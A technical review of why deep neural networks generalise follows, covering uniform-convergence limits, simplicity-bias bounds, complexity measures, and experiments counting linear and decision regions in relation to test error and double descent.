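Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the output for an example with label +1 to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. This altered dataset is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on every typical dataset to be close to its true error, and one can't dismiss the altered dataset as atypical for this classifier without dismissing it for all the others. If the true error is at most ε, the bound is therefore at least 1 − ε.

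Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. It learned to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary bulges around each training point, where new data almost never fall. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many microscopic irregularities.

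The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be above or below the true error, although only a training error far below the true error matters for overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing methods produce either two-sided bounds or bounds that are no better in these examples. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or similar penalties.

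### Soft preferences for simple functions

In a second reply, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that a learner can safely use a class that can fit anything, provided it prefers simple functions among those that fit. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows rapidly with the power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a straight line, it fits them with a straight line, because the higher powers are penalised more heavily and aren't needed. Random-label experiments therefore don't reveal anything peculiar to neural networks.

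The preference enters a generalisation bound as a weight P(h) for each function h, fixed before anyone sees the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on m examples by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). Allow each function a failure probability of δ·P(h), so that the total is at most δ, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

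true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound does not depend on the size of the class. If a code fixed in advance describes h in C bits, then P(h) can be 2^−C, and the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. With 50,000 images, a description of 1,000 bytes gives a gap of at most 24 percentage points, and the bound becomes useless above about 18,000 bytes. The network with 1,735,178 parameters takes nearly seven million bytes when stored in the usual way. Some networks can nevertheless be compressed strongly. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a model with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

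Such bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones, because a network that has memorised random labels can't have a short description. They are also consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, where the weights store the noise of every training example and so can't be described briefly either. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in 2019 that the small bounds then available mostly applied to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks, so these bounds did not fully explain why the original networks generalise.

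Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the preference directly by changing its strength. They studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible lists of seven binary digits. They trained networks on 64 of the lists and tested them on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit any training set perfectly. They measured a function's complexity K by the length of its 128 outputs after a standard kind of compression.

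The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K, so a learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data would nearly always pick a complicated one, and its predictions would be no better than chance. In tanh networks whose random weights had a scale of σ_w = 1, the probability of each function fell roughly like 2^−K. This cancelled the growth in their number, so the networks were about as likely to produce a simple function as a complicated one. With σ_w = 8, deep in the chaotic phase that Poole and colleagues described, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complicated ones. The σ_w = 8 networks did much worse than the σ_w = 1 networks when the function to be learned was simple, and both did badly when it was very complicated.

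Capacity can't explain this difference, because both kinds of network had the same architecture and could compute the same functions. Mingard and colleagues also tested what happened when they discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit beyond the complexity of the true function steadily increased the random learner's error, but hardly affected the network with σ_w = 1. A larger σ_w, which makes random networks produce more complicated curves, also led to worse generalisation on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

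### Simple by what standard?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts use "simplicity" in a sense the classical theory never justified. The classical theorem is about the simplicity of a class of functions and doesn't assume that the true pattern is simple, whereas the new accounts are about the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the choice of code. A code could assign its shortest codeword to the tent map applied 20 times, and Wilson's bound would then be very tight for that function even though it has about a million pieces.

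The bound holds whatever code is used, but it is small only if some function with a short description fits the data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a function exists. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the explanation relies on an assumption about real data. Wilson partly accepts this, since he cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour low complexity. They still disagree about whether such evidence is an explanation or itself needs explaining.

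The kind of simplicity that networks prefer is also hard to define. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg doubts that the preference found in random ReLU networks approximates a universal standard of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports such a link, arguing that keeping the weights small already strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. But small weights don't reliably indicate low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a linear method that finds the smallest weights consistent with the training labels. Preprocessing the images raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

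Whether a preference for simple functions helps depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that this preference in ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. The number of linear regions, like simplicity, is a property of a single function, so a low count could at most predict low test error for particular kinds of network and data, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

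## Whether linear-region counts track test error

Having more linear regions could go with either lower or higher test error. Networks with more regions should do better if useful tasks need functions with many pieces, but they should do worse on new data than on the training data if a high count is a sign of an unnecessarily complicated function. Researchers have tested this by training many networks, counting regions close to the data and comparing the counts with test results. These comparisons can easily mislead because the settings that change the number of regions also affect test error in other ways.

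### What a fair test requires

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures, quantities that are supposed to rise with the generalisation gap. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set contained 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, dropout and weight decay. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in that loss would otherwise help to predict the gap.

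They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. It is the share of pairs in which the network with the higher value also has the larger gap, minus the share in which the order is reversed, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, four networks form six pairs, and if five agree and one disagrees, τ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

A measure can have a high τ without explaining the gap. If adding layers changes both, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings to get Ψ. They gave the example of an artificial measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. It would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

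| Measure | τ, only depth varies | τ, only width varies | τ, all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the product of the layers' norms | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Sharpness measures how small a change to the trained weights can noticeably raise the training error.

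Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment, so the number of parameters ranked networks of different depths almost exactly backwards. The typical number of linear regions also grows with the number of neurons, so it would probably rank them backwards too. Jiang and colleagues did not test region counts.

An average can also hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory is only as strong as its worst prediction. They tested 24 of these measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, and trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting. Every measure had at least one pair for which it predicted the wrong direction across all the seeds. They also discarded comparisons where the difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish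 from random variation. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained, so a test that included all 4,000 would mostly score the measures on noise.

A good measure should also stay roughly constant when performance does. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Fashion-MNIST training sets of different sizes. With one common optimiser, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was above 100,000 for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three setups. The path norm was one of the better measures in the table above, so success in one set of experiments does not guarantee that a measure is reliable.

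### Transitions and the Jacobian norm

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test that includes a region count, a comparison of two measures on fully connected image classifiers.

The first measure counts transitions, the neuron switches that mark boundaries between activation regions. Novak and colleagues made shifted copies of a test image, joined them by straight lines into a closed loop, and counted the transitions along it in about a million small steps. The loop stays near the data because the shifted copies still look like natural images.

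The second is the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's class probabilities with respect to the inputs, and its norm ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If one adds independent random noise of variance ε to every input, the squared change in the probabilities is on average about

ε·‖J‖².

If the Jacobian norm is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the probabilities typically change by about 0.02. Novak and colleagues average the norm over test images. Neither measure uses the images' labels.

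Both measures depend strongly on location in the input space. Novak and colleagues trained a network with 20 layers of 200 neurons on MNIST 128 times and followed ellipses through its input space. On ellipses through three training images, both measures dropped sharply near each image and were higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. On random ellipses far from any data, they stayed roughly uniform. A count over the whole input space would therefore mostly describe places where the network never receives an input.

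To relate the measures to generalisation, Novak and colleagues first compared pairs of networks that differed in one choice: true or random labels, training with or without data augmentation, ReLU or a saturating activation function, and small batches or the full training set at every step. In all four comparisons, the choice that gave the smaller generalisation gap also gave the lower Jacobian norm. The number of transitions tracked the gap for labels, augmentation and activation functions, but not for batch size, where the optimisers also differed.

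They then trained 335,671 networks, with widths from 1 to 65,536 neurons, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions and five optimisers. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data, they kept only settings that reached 100% training accuracy, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. Among these, a higher Jacobian norm went with a larger generalisation gap. The number of transitions had no general correlation with the gap, because it depended heavily on the number of neurons. The network that generalised best had the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest network that could fit the training set.

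The success of the Jacobian norm has a partly simple explanation. It uses probabilities, which hardly change when the network is very confident. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the derivatives of that probability are roughly proportional to

p·(1 − p).

This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A low average norm on test images therefore partly means that the network is confident about them, which is usually a good sign. But the factor is just as small when p is 0.01 and the network is confidently wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. The norm predicted test performance less well when they used the raw outputs instead of probabilities.

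The large experiment also varied most settings together, so it does not remove shared causes in the way Jiang and colleagues recommend. None of the networks had biases, so the regions of the ReLU networks were all cones with their tips at the origin. Still, it is easy to understand why transitions fail to track test error across network sizes, since each extra neuron adds boundaries whether or not they change the function much.

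### Regions of unequal importance

Gamba and colleagues tested whether counts fail because they treat all regions alike. They measured how far a network's output departs from a straight line between two inputs. For one output f and a line segment from x₀ to x₁, their "absolute deviation" is

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

where the integral runs along the segment and a changes at a constant rate from f(x₀) to f(x₁). It is the area between the graph of f and the straight line that joins its ends.

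The functions from earlier sections show how absolute deviation differs from a count of linear pieces. The tent begins and ends at 0, so its absolute deviation between 0 and 1 is the area under it, 1/2. Applying the tent 20 times gives a sawtooth s with 1,048,576 pieces, but its absolute deviation is also 1/2. The function x + s(x)/(100·2²⁰) has the same number of pieces as s, but its graph is almost a straight line, so its absolute deviation is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

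Gamba and colleagues joined each of 1,024 CIFAR-10 training images to slightly shifted copies of itself in a closed loop of eight segments. They stepped along the loop from one region boundary to the next rather than sampling at even intervals, so they found every region longer than a tiny threshold. This let them measure much larger networks than earlier exact counts had covered, including ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. For each loop they recorded the region density and the absolute deviation, combining the network's ten outputs into one number.

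### Double descent

The two measures differed most clearly in an experiment on double descent. Researchers often find that as a neural network grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. The traditional account predicts the first fall and a rise as the model begins to fit noise, but not the second fall.

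Gamba and colleagues reproduced this pattern with ResNet18s of increasing base width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels and no data augmentation. The base width sets the size of all the layers and is 64 in the standard network.

| Base width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Region density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | falls, but stays above 30% | falls | low | rises |
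| From 4 to 16 | falls to zero | rises to its peak | rises to its peak | rises |
| Above 16 | stays at zero | falls again | falls | rises |

The number of regions therefore does not reflect the second fall in test error. The widest networks have the most regions, but neighbouring regions compute more similar functions, so the output is closer to a straight line. Novak and colleagues had suggested that larger networks might behave this way because they have many solutions available, including smoother ones, whereas a network barely large enough to fit its training data has few and may need extreme weights.

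In this experiment, as in that of Novak and colleagues, network size could be making the relationship between regions and error look stronger than it is. Gamba and colleagues also compared networks that had the same architecture and differed only in training. The table shows the percentage of loops on which the measure was higher for the training method named first. VGG8 is an eight-layer convolutional network without residual connections.

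| Comparison | Deviation, VGG8 | Density, VGG8 | Deviation, ResNet18 | Density, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation against augmentation | 98 | 66 | 100 | 3 |
| 20% noisy labels against clean labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 100% noisy labels against clean labels | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Noisy labels raised the region density on nearly all loops in ResNet18 and lowered it on all of them in VGG8. The number of neurons did not change, so it cannot explain these effects. A rule such as "more regions mean worse generalisation" would hold for ResNet18 but fail for VGG8, and Dziugaite and colleagues look for this kind of failure. Across all their training conditions, Gamba and colleagues found that networks with the same region density could have very different test errors.

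Absolute deviation did better, but it isn't a reliable predictor of test error either, and Gamba and colleagues did not propose it as one. A network that hardly responds to its input has a low deviation and a high test error, like the narrowest networks in the experiment. The measure also depends on the scale of the outputs, so multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by ten makes the deviation ten times larger without changing any predicted label. Region density is unaffected by this scaling, but it counts every boundary equally, including those that don't affect the label. Some researchers have therefore counted decision regions instead.

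### Networks of the same size

The fairest test of whether region counts track test error compares networks with the same number of neurons. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) studied small MNIST networks whose linear regions Serra and colleagues had already counted exactly. The networks had 22 hidden neurons split between two layers, with ten trained networks for each of the 21 possible splits.

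They also found a faster way to estimate the count. They pick a few neurons at random and require an odd number of them to be on, which rules out about half of the possible activation patterns. They keep adding conditions like this until no pattern satisfies them all. If some pattern usually satisfies r conditions, the network probably has more than 2^(r−1) regions. The method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting for networks with many regions, and even its rougher estimates were good enough to compare networks.

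Serra and Ramalingam report that the number of regions is related to accuracy when both layers have at least four neurons, which leaves 15 of the 21 divisions, or 150 networks. But the direction of the relationship is unclear. Their conclusion describes a "negative correlation with accuracy", which literally means that networks with more regions were less accurate. If they meant error instead, networks with more regions were more accurate.

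Even a clear correlation between region count and test error could arise because both depend on how the neurons are divided between the layers. Moving neurons from the second layer to the first tends to increase the number of regions, because a narrow first layer limits what the second can do. The same change could affect accuracy for other reasons, such as by letting more information about the image reach the second layer. Comparing only networks with the same division of neurons would remove this shared cause, but with ten networks in each group, the comparison would have little statistical power.

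### Choosing an architecture before training

Some researchers use region counts to choose between architectures rather than to explain how well a trained network generalises. Automatic architecture search has to compare many designs, and training each one takes a lot of computation. TE-NAS, which Chen, Gong and Wang introduced in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021), instead scores designs at their random starting weights. It combines an estimate of the number of linear regions, where more is better, with an estimate of how easily the network will train. If the chosen design performs well, that result therefore can't be attributed to the region count alone.

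A useful region count should rank designs better than the number of parameters, which is a much simpler measure. Random networks with more neurons typically have more regions, so ranking designs by region count partly ranks them by size. Designs with more convolutional layers, for example, usually have more ReLUs and more parameters. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared many training-free scores and found that counting parameters or arithmetic operations was a competitive alternative.

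Region counts can help to select a good design despite the negative results above, because they increase with network size and larger networks often do better on image tasks. But for the same reason, they have the wrong sign as a measure of harmful complexity, as the number of parameters did in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. To show that regions matter apart from network size, a study would have to compare designs with equal numbers of parameters and neurons.

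### Raising the number of regions on purpose

An experiment that changes the number of regions directly could avoid some of these problems. Milkert and colleagues built networks that start with exponentially many regions. These networks fitted simple curves more accurately, but their modified VGG16 finished with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the original.

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, tried to create more regions near the data during ordinary training. Within a linear region, the distance from an input x to the flat surface on which a neuron switches is

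|z(x)| / ‖a‖,

where z is the neuron's pre-activation and a its gradient with respect to the input. If the pre-activation is 0.2 and the gradient has length 2, the boundary is 0.1 away. Wei and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each extra boundary that cuts through a small neighbourhood of x adds at least one region there.

Their method adds a penalty on large pre-activations to the training error. For each layer, it takes the length of the vector of pre-activations, divides it by the number of neurons and averages over a batch of examples. Earlier layers get more weight because their boundaries divide the input space on a larger scale. In a network with five hidden layers, the first gets five times the weight of the last. The penalty shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training.

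A smaller penalty does not guarantee more regions. Halving a neuron's weights and bias halves both its pre-activation and its gradient, so the boundary does not move. Wei and colleagues tested the method in small experiments, first training networks with two inputs on 500 points and counting the regions exactly. Here, however, the penalty worked as intended. It moved the boundaries closer to the data and increased the number of regions, with and without residual connections and batch normalisation. Accuracy on new points was higher for most of training. On two interlocking crescents and on a task with concentric rings, the penalty again increased the number of regions and improved accuracy early in training.

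Wei and colleagues trained VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, with three random seeds for each setting. With the penalty, all four learned faster at first and ended with accuracy similar to that of ordinary training, or in some cases slightly higher. The researchers did not count regions in these networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of regions increased or whether any increase caused the faster start.

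The result for the vision transformer suggests that the improvement in accuracy has a cause other than linear regions. A transformer has no exact linear regions, yet the penalty improved its accuracy as it did for the other networks, and Wei and colleagues do not attribute this improvement to regions. Keeping pre-activations small may help early training in some other way, for example by controlling the scale of the signals. A control experiment could test this by reducing the pre-activations by the same amount without moving the region boundaries.

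Jiang and colleagues had warned that adding a measure to the training objective is a hard way to test it. The extra term can make optimisation harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the measure, and ordinary training may already control the same quantity. So similar final accuracy doesn't prove that the number of regions is irrelevant.

Wei and colleagues also tried keeping the penalty at full strength throughout training, which gave lower final accuracy than letting it fade. They attribute this to a conflict between keeping boundaries close to the data and separating the classes. Their explanation fits Novak and colleagues' finding that trained networks have few transitions around their training images. Later researchers studied this pattern with a measure called local complexity.

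## Counting decision regions instead of linear regions

Counting decision regions leaves out every boundary between linear regions that doesn't affect a label. The number of decision regions can be much lower than the number of linear regions, but it can also be higher.

For inputs x and y between 0 and 1, the function x + s(x)/(100·2²⁰), where s is the tent function applied 20 times, has 1,048,576 linear regions, all of them thin vertical strips. If the label is 1 when the function is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, there are only two decision regions. The function increases with x and equals 1/2 at x = 1/2, so the decision boundary is the straight line x = 1/2.

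A function can also have more decision regions than linear pieces. Between 0 and 1, t(t(x)) has four linear pieces. Each crosses the threshold of 1/2, so the label runs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and there are five decision regions. With a single output, k pieces along a line allow at most k + 1 regions. With ten classes, even one linear piece can contain ten labels, because each of the ten outputs can be the largest on a different part of it.

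### Fragmentation on planes through the data

Counting the connected parts of each class in the full input space would give its β0, but this is infeasible for image classifiers. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, count them on planes instead. They pick three training images, label many points on the plane through them, and count the connected patches of points with the same label. The fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 triplets.

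The planes have to pass through real images. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled pixels, the decision regions were large and smooth. They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough is nearly constant over most of the space of possible images.

They applied the score to double descent, using ResNet-18s of increasing width trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Test error peaked near width 10, where the networks could just fit the training data, and then fell. The fragmentation score followed the same pattern, with a sharp peak, whereas the density of linear regions had kept rising in the similar experiment by Gamba and colleagues. Without wrong labels, the score still had a small peak near width 7.

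Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragmentation at the peak is unnecessary for fitting the data. A network that fits a mislabelled image needs a region with the wrong label around it. But wide networks also fit nearly all the mislabelled images, with fewer regions than networks at the peak, and the regions around those images grow with width.

### Why rescaling the weights leaves the count unchanged

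Doubling the output layer's weights and biases doubles the margin but does not change any predicted label. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Both operations therefore leave the number of decision regions unchanged, although they generally change the size of the weights.

In a more realistic case, Zhang and Louis prove that, for certain networks, two training schedules produce the same classifier at every step. Measures based on the size of the weights can still grow by orders of magnitude under one of the schedules, but the decision-region count must be the same under both. Linear-region counts are also unchanged by rescaling, so decision-region counts have this advantage only over norms and margins.

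### A correlation of 0.98

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, tested whether the number of decision regions predicts the generalisation gap. They defined the count for line segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts with training images at the corners, and mostly used segments. For each segment, they chose two training images at random, found the network's predicted class at 200 evenly spaced points between them, and counted the stretches where the class stayed the same. They then averaged the counts over 100 segments. Finer grids and more segments hardly changed the average.

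For a network that fits its training data, this average is at least about 1.9. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so two random training images belong to different classes about 90% of the time. If the network labels both correctly, the segment between them passes through at least two regions.

The main experiment used three convolutional architectures, ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18, on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained each with every combination of three settings, using three random seeds per combination:

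- a learning rate of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001;
- a batch size of 256, 512 or 1,024;
- a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷.

The correlation between the region count and the generalisation gap was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally produced fewer regions. The output margin and the distance the weights had moved during training correlated only weakly with the gap.

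They then repeated the comparison with nine architectures, varying one part of the method at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the architectures.

| Variation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None (CIFAR-10, segments, plain gradient descent) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Slices with two to five dimensions | 0.84 | 0.99 |
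| Adam optimiser | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Adagrad optimiser | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Segments from a training image in a random direction | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The correlation holds only late in training, so the count is useful for ranking finished networks. For ResNet18 the correlation was −0.53 after 20 epochs and reached 0.98 at epoch 100. The count barely changes as the gap grows during training. Between epochs 20 and 200 the average gap grew from 11.2 to 31.6 percentage points, while the average count went from 3.14 to 3.26.

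Networks with the same number of regions can also have different gaps, depending on data augmentation. When Li and colleagues added random cropping and flipping of the training images, the whole curve relating region count to gap shifted vertically.

An average gap of 31.6 points also means that these ResNet-18s averaged at most 68.4% test accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with cropping and flipping, reached 95.3%. Many of the networks in the comparison were therefore far worse than a well-trained one, and the correlation may be weaker among accurate networks. The ImageNet networks did use cropping and flipping, and most of their correlations were lower.

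### The theorem on large learning rates

Li and colleagues also prove that a large learning rate limits the number of regions in a simple network. It has one hidden layer, no biases, and the output

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_p·ReLU(w_p·x),

where each aᵢ stays fixed at 1 or −1 and the sign of f gives the label. Gradient descent with learning rate η minimises the squared error on all N training examples at once. The theorem assumes that

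- every training input has length at least r;
- no neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero at a training input;
- from some step onwards, the sharpness is of order 1/η.

Sharpness here means the largest curvature of the training error as the weights vary. In experiments it often hovers around 2/η, a pattern known as the edge of stability, but the theorem assumes this rather than deriving it. Under these conditions, the average number of regions between two training inputs is at most of order N/(r²η). The argument is short:

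1. Along a segment, each neuron switches at most once. If K neurons switch, f has at most K + 1 linear pieces and the segment has at most K + 2 decision regions.
2. A neuron that switches is on at exactly one end of the segment. K is therefore at most the number of neurons that are on at one end plus the number that are on at the other.
3. The curvature of the error on one example is the number of neurons that are on, multiplied by the squared length of the input. The overall sharpness is therefore at least r²/N times the average number of neurons that are on.
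4. A high learning rate means low sharpness, so few neurons can be on and there can be few regions.

With a sharpness of 2/η, the limit is 4N/(r²η) + 2. For N = 50,000 examples, a learning rate of η = 0.1 and r² = 3,072 (CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values with an average square of 1), the limit is about 650 regions. The deeper networks in the experiments averaged between 2 and 20. The limit also rises with the amount of data. Li and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in the worst case, since N points on a line with alternating labels require many regions.

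The theorem does not involve test error, and its proof derives the bound on decision regions from a bound on the number of linear pieces. The result therefore gives no reason to expect decision regions to predict the gap better than linear regions do.

### Other explanations for the correlation

The main experiment varies only three training settings, including the learning rate, which varies by a factor of 100. A low learning rate could independently increase both the number of regions and the gap. Comparing networks with the same learning rate would test this, but the published correlations pool networks trained at all three rates.

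Mouton, Rabe and colleagues had already run a harder test in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024), using a public benchmark of trained convolutional networks. The benchmark has eight tasks, each with one family of architectures and one dataset. They counted decision regions on planes through three training images of the same class. They also measured "foreign-class coverage", the share of the sampled area that the network assigns to any other class.

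The table gives Kendall's τ and an information score. The score measures how much a quantity reveals about the gap once some training settings are known, taking the least favourable choice of those settings. A score of 0 means the quantity reveals nothing.

| Task | τ, region count | τ, foreign-class coverage | Information, region count | Information, foreign-class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
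| 1 | −0.23 | 0.02 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 13.09 | 27.64 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 15.92 | 29.49 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31.23 | 22.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 37.14 | 40.10 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.53 | 16.45 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 10.91 | 9.99 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 17.46 | 37.24 |

On most tasks the count is still informative when the settings are known, so a shared cause probably doesn't explain the whole relationship. But the relationship is much weaker than in Li and colleagues' experiments, and on task 1 it has the wrong sign. The different scoring explains only a little of the difference in strength, since a correlation of 0.98 between two jointly Gaussian quantities corresponds to a τ of about 0.87, and the average τ over the last four tasks was 0.54.

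Measuring the area of the wrongly labelled regions worked better on average than counting them, which makes sense because a count ignores their size. On the last four tasks, foreign-class coverage had an average information score of 25.94, close to the 27.26 of the best competing measure.

Mouton and colleagues also confirmed the double-descent peak in smaller convolutional networks, with 10% of the labels reassigned at random. The overall size of the weights had no matching peak, so large weights alone do not explain the fragmentation.

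*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates a related measure, the volume of a thin layer around the decision boundary, in networks trained with different amounts of dropout. In convolutional networks, generalisation was consistently best around a local minimum of this volume near the training data. In fully connected networks, the relationship changed with the dataset and even with the optimiser.

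A low region count does not guarantee a small generalisation gap, even if the two are strongly correlated. A flat boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions can fit any two-class labels on 3,073 points in general position. If the labels are random, the training error is zero and the test error is 50%, yet no line segment crosses more than two decision regions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar failure for smoothness around the training points. In networks trained on entirely random labels, smoothness still followed the double-descent pattern as the networks grew, but it no longer matched generalisation.

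### What a slice can split

A slice can divide a region that is connected in the full space. If one class occupies a flat ring, a line segment across the middle passes through the ring, the hole and the ring again. The segment then has three regions, two of which belong to the same connected ring.

Real decision regions seem to behave like this. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between images that an ImageNet classifier gave the same label. If the straight line left the class, they moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for every pair they tried, even when one end was random noise altered to get the right label. A random point on the straight line between two real images with the same label belonged to that class only about 80% of the time. A small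 MNIST network in *Neural Expansion* (2026) also changed its predicted label several times along some straight lines between images of the same digit.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the search from paths to surfaces. For six ImageNet classifiers, they joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed in that class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, though they checked the labels at a fine but finite resolution. The simplest surface stayed in the class in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the classifier.

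If each class forms one connected region, β0 is the same for every network, so it cannot predict the gap. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, networks with no hidden layer wider than the input always have connected decision regions. One condition is that the activation function can output every real number, as the leaky ReLU can. Slice counts vary even when β0 does not, because they measure how often lines and planes leave a class and return to it.

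A useless classifier can also have few decision regions on a slice. Li and colleagues' networks averaged 1.13 regions before training, because an untrained network gives almost every input the same label. Swaminathan and Akgün removed this bias from CIFAR-100 networks by subtracting each output's average. The untrained networks then gave only 7% of the sampled points on the simplest surface the same label as the four images at its corners, compared with 82% for trained networks.

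### Counting the pieces of the boundary

A count of decision regions captures little of the boundary's shape. A straight line and a jagged line with 10,000 segments both divide a plane into two regions. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) instead counts the flat pieces that make up the decision boundary. The function |x| + |y| − 1 is zero on a diamond, so it has four boundary pieces, four linear regions and two decision regions. The example with 1,048,576 strips has only one boundary piece.

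Piwek and colleagues write the network's output as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of a finite list of affine functions. The boundary is where F = G. To find it, they merge the two lists and look for places where the largest function changes from one in F's list to one in G's, or the reverse. For the diamond, F's list is x + y, x − y, −x + y and −x − y, and G's list contains only the constant 1. The constant is the largest inside the diamond, and a different one of the other four is the largest beyond each side.

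The count was tested on networks with two hidden layers that classified points in a plane. In the harder task, the classes formed a spiral and each hidden layer had 30 neurons. The experiments compared ordinary training with training on randomly disturbed points and with adversarial training, which uses points altered to increase the error. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Network | Boundary pieces | All linear pieces | Test accuracy, % | Robustness to noise, % |
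|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2 | – |
| Ordinary training | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15 | 98.1 |
| Adversarial training | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35 | 98.9 |

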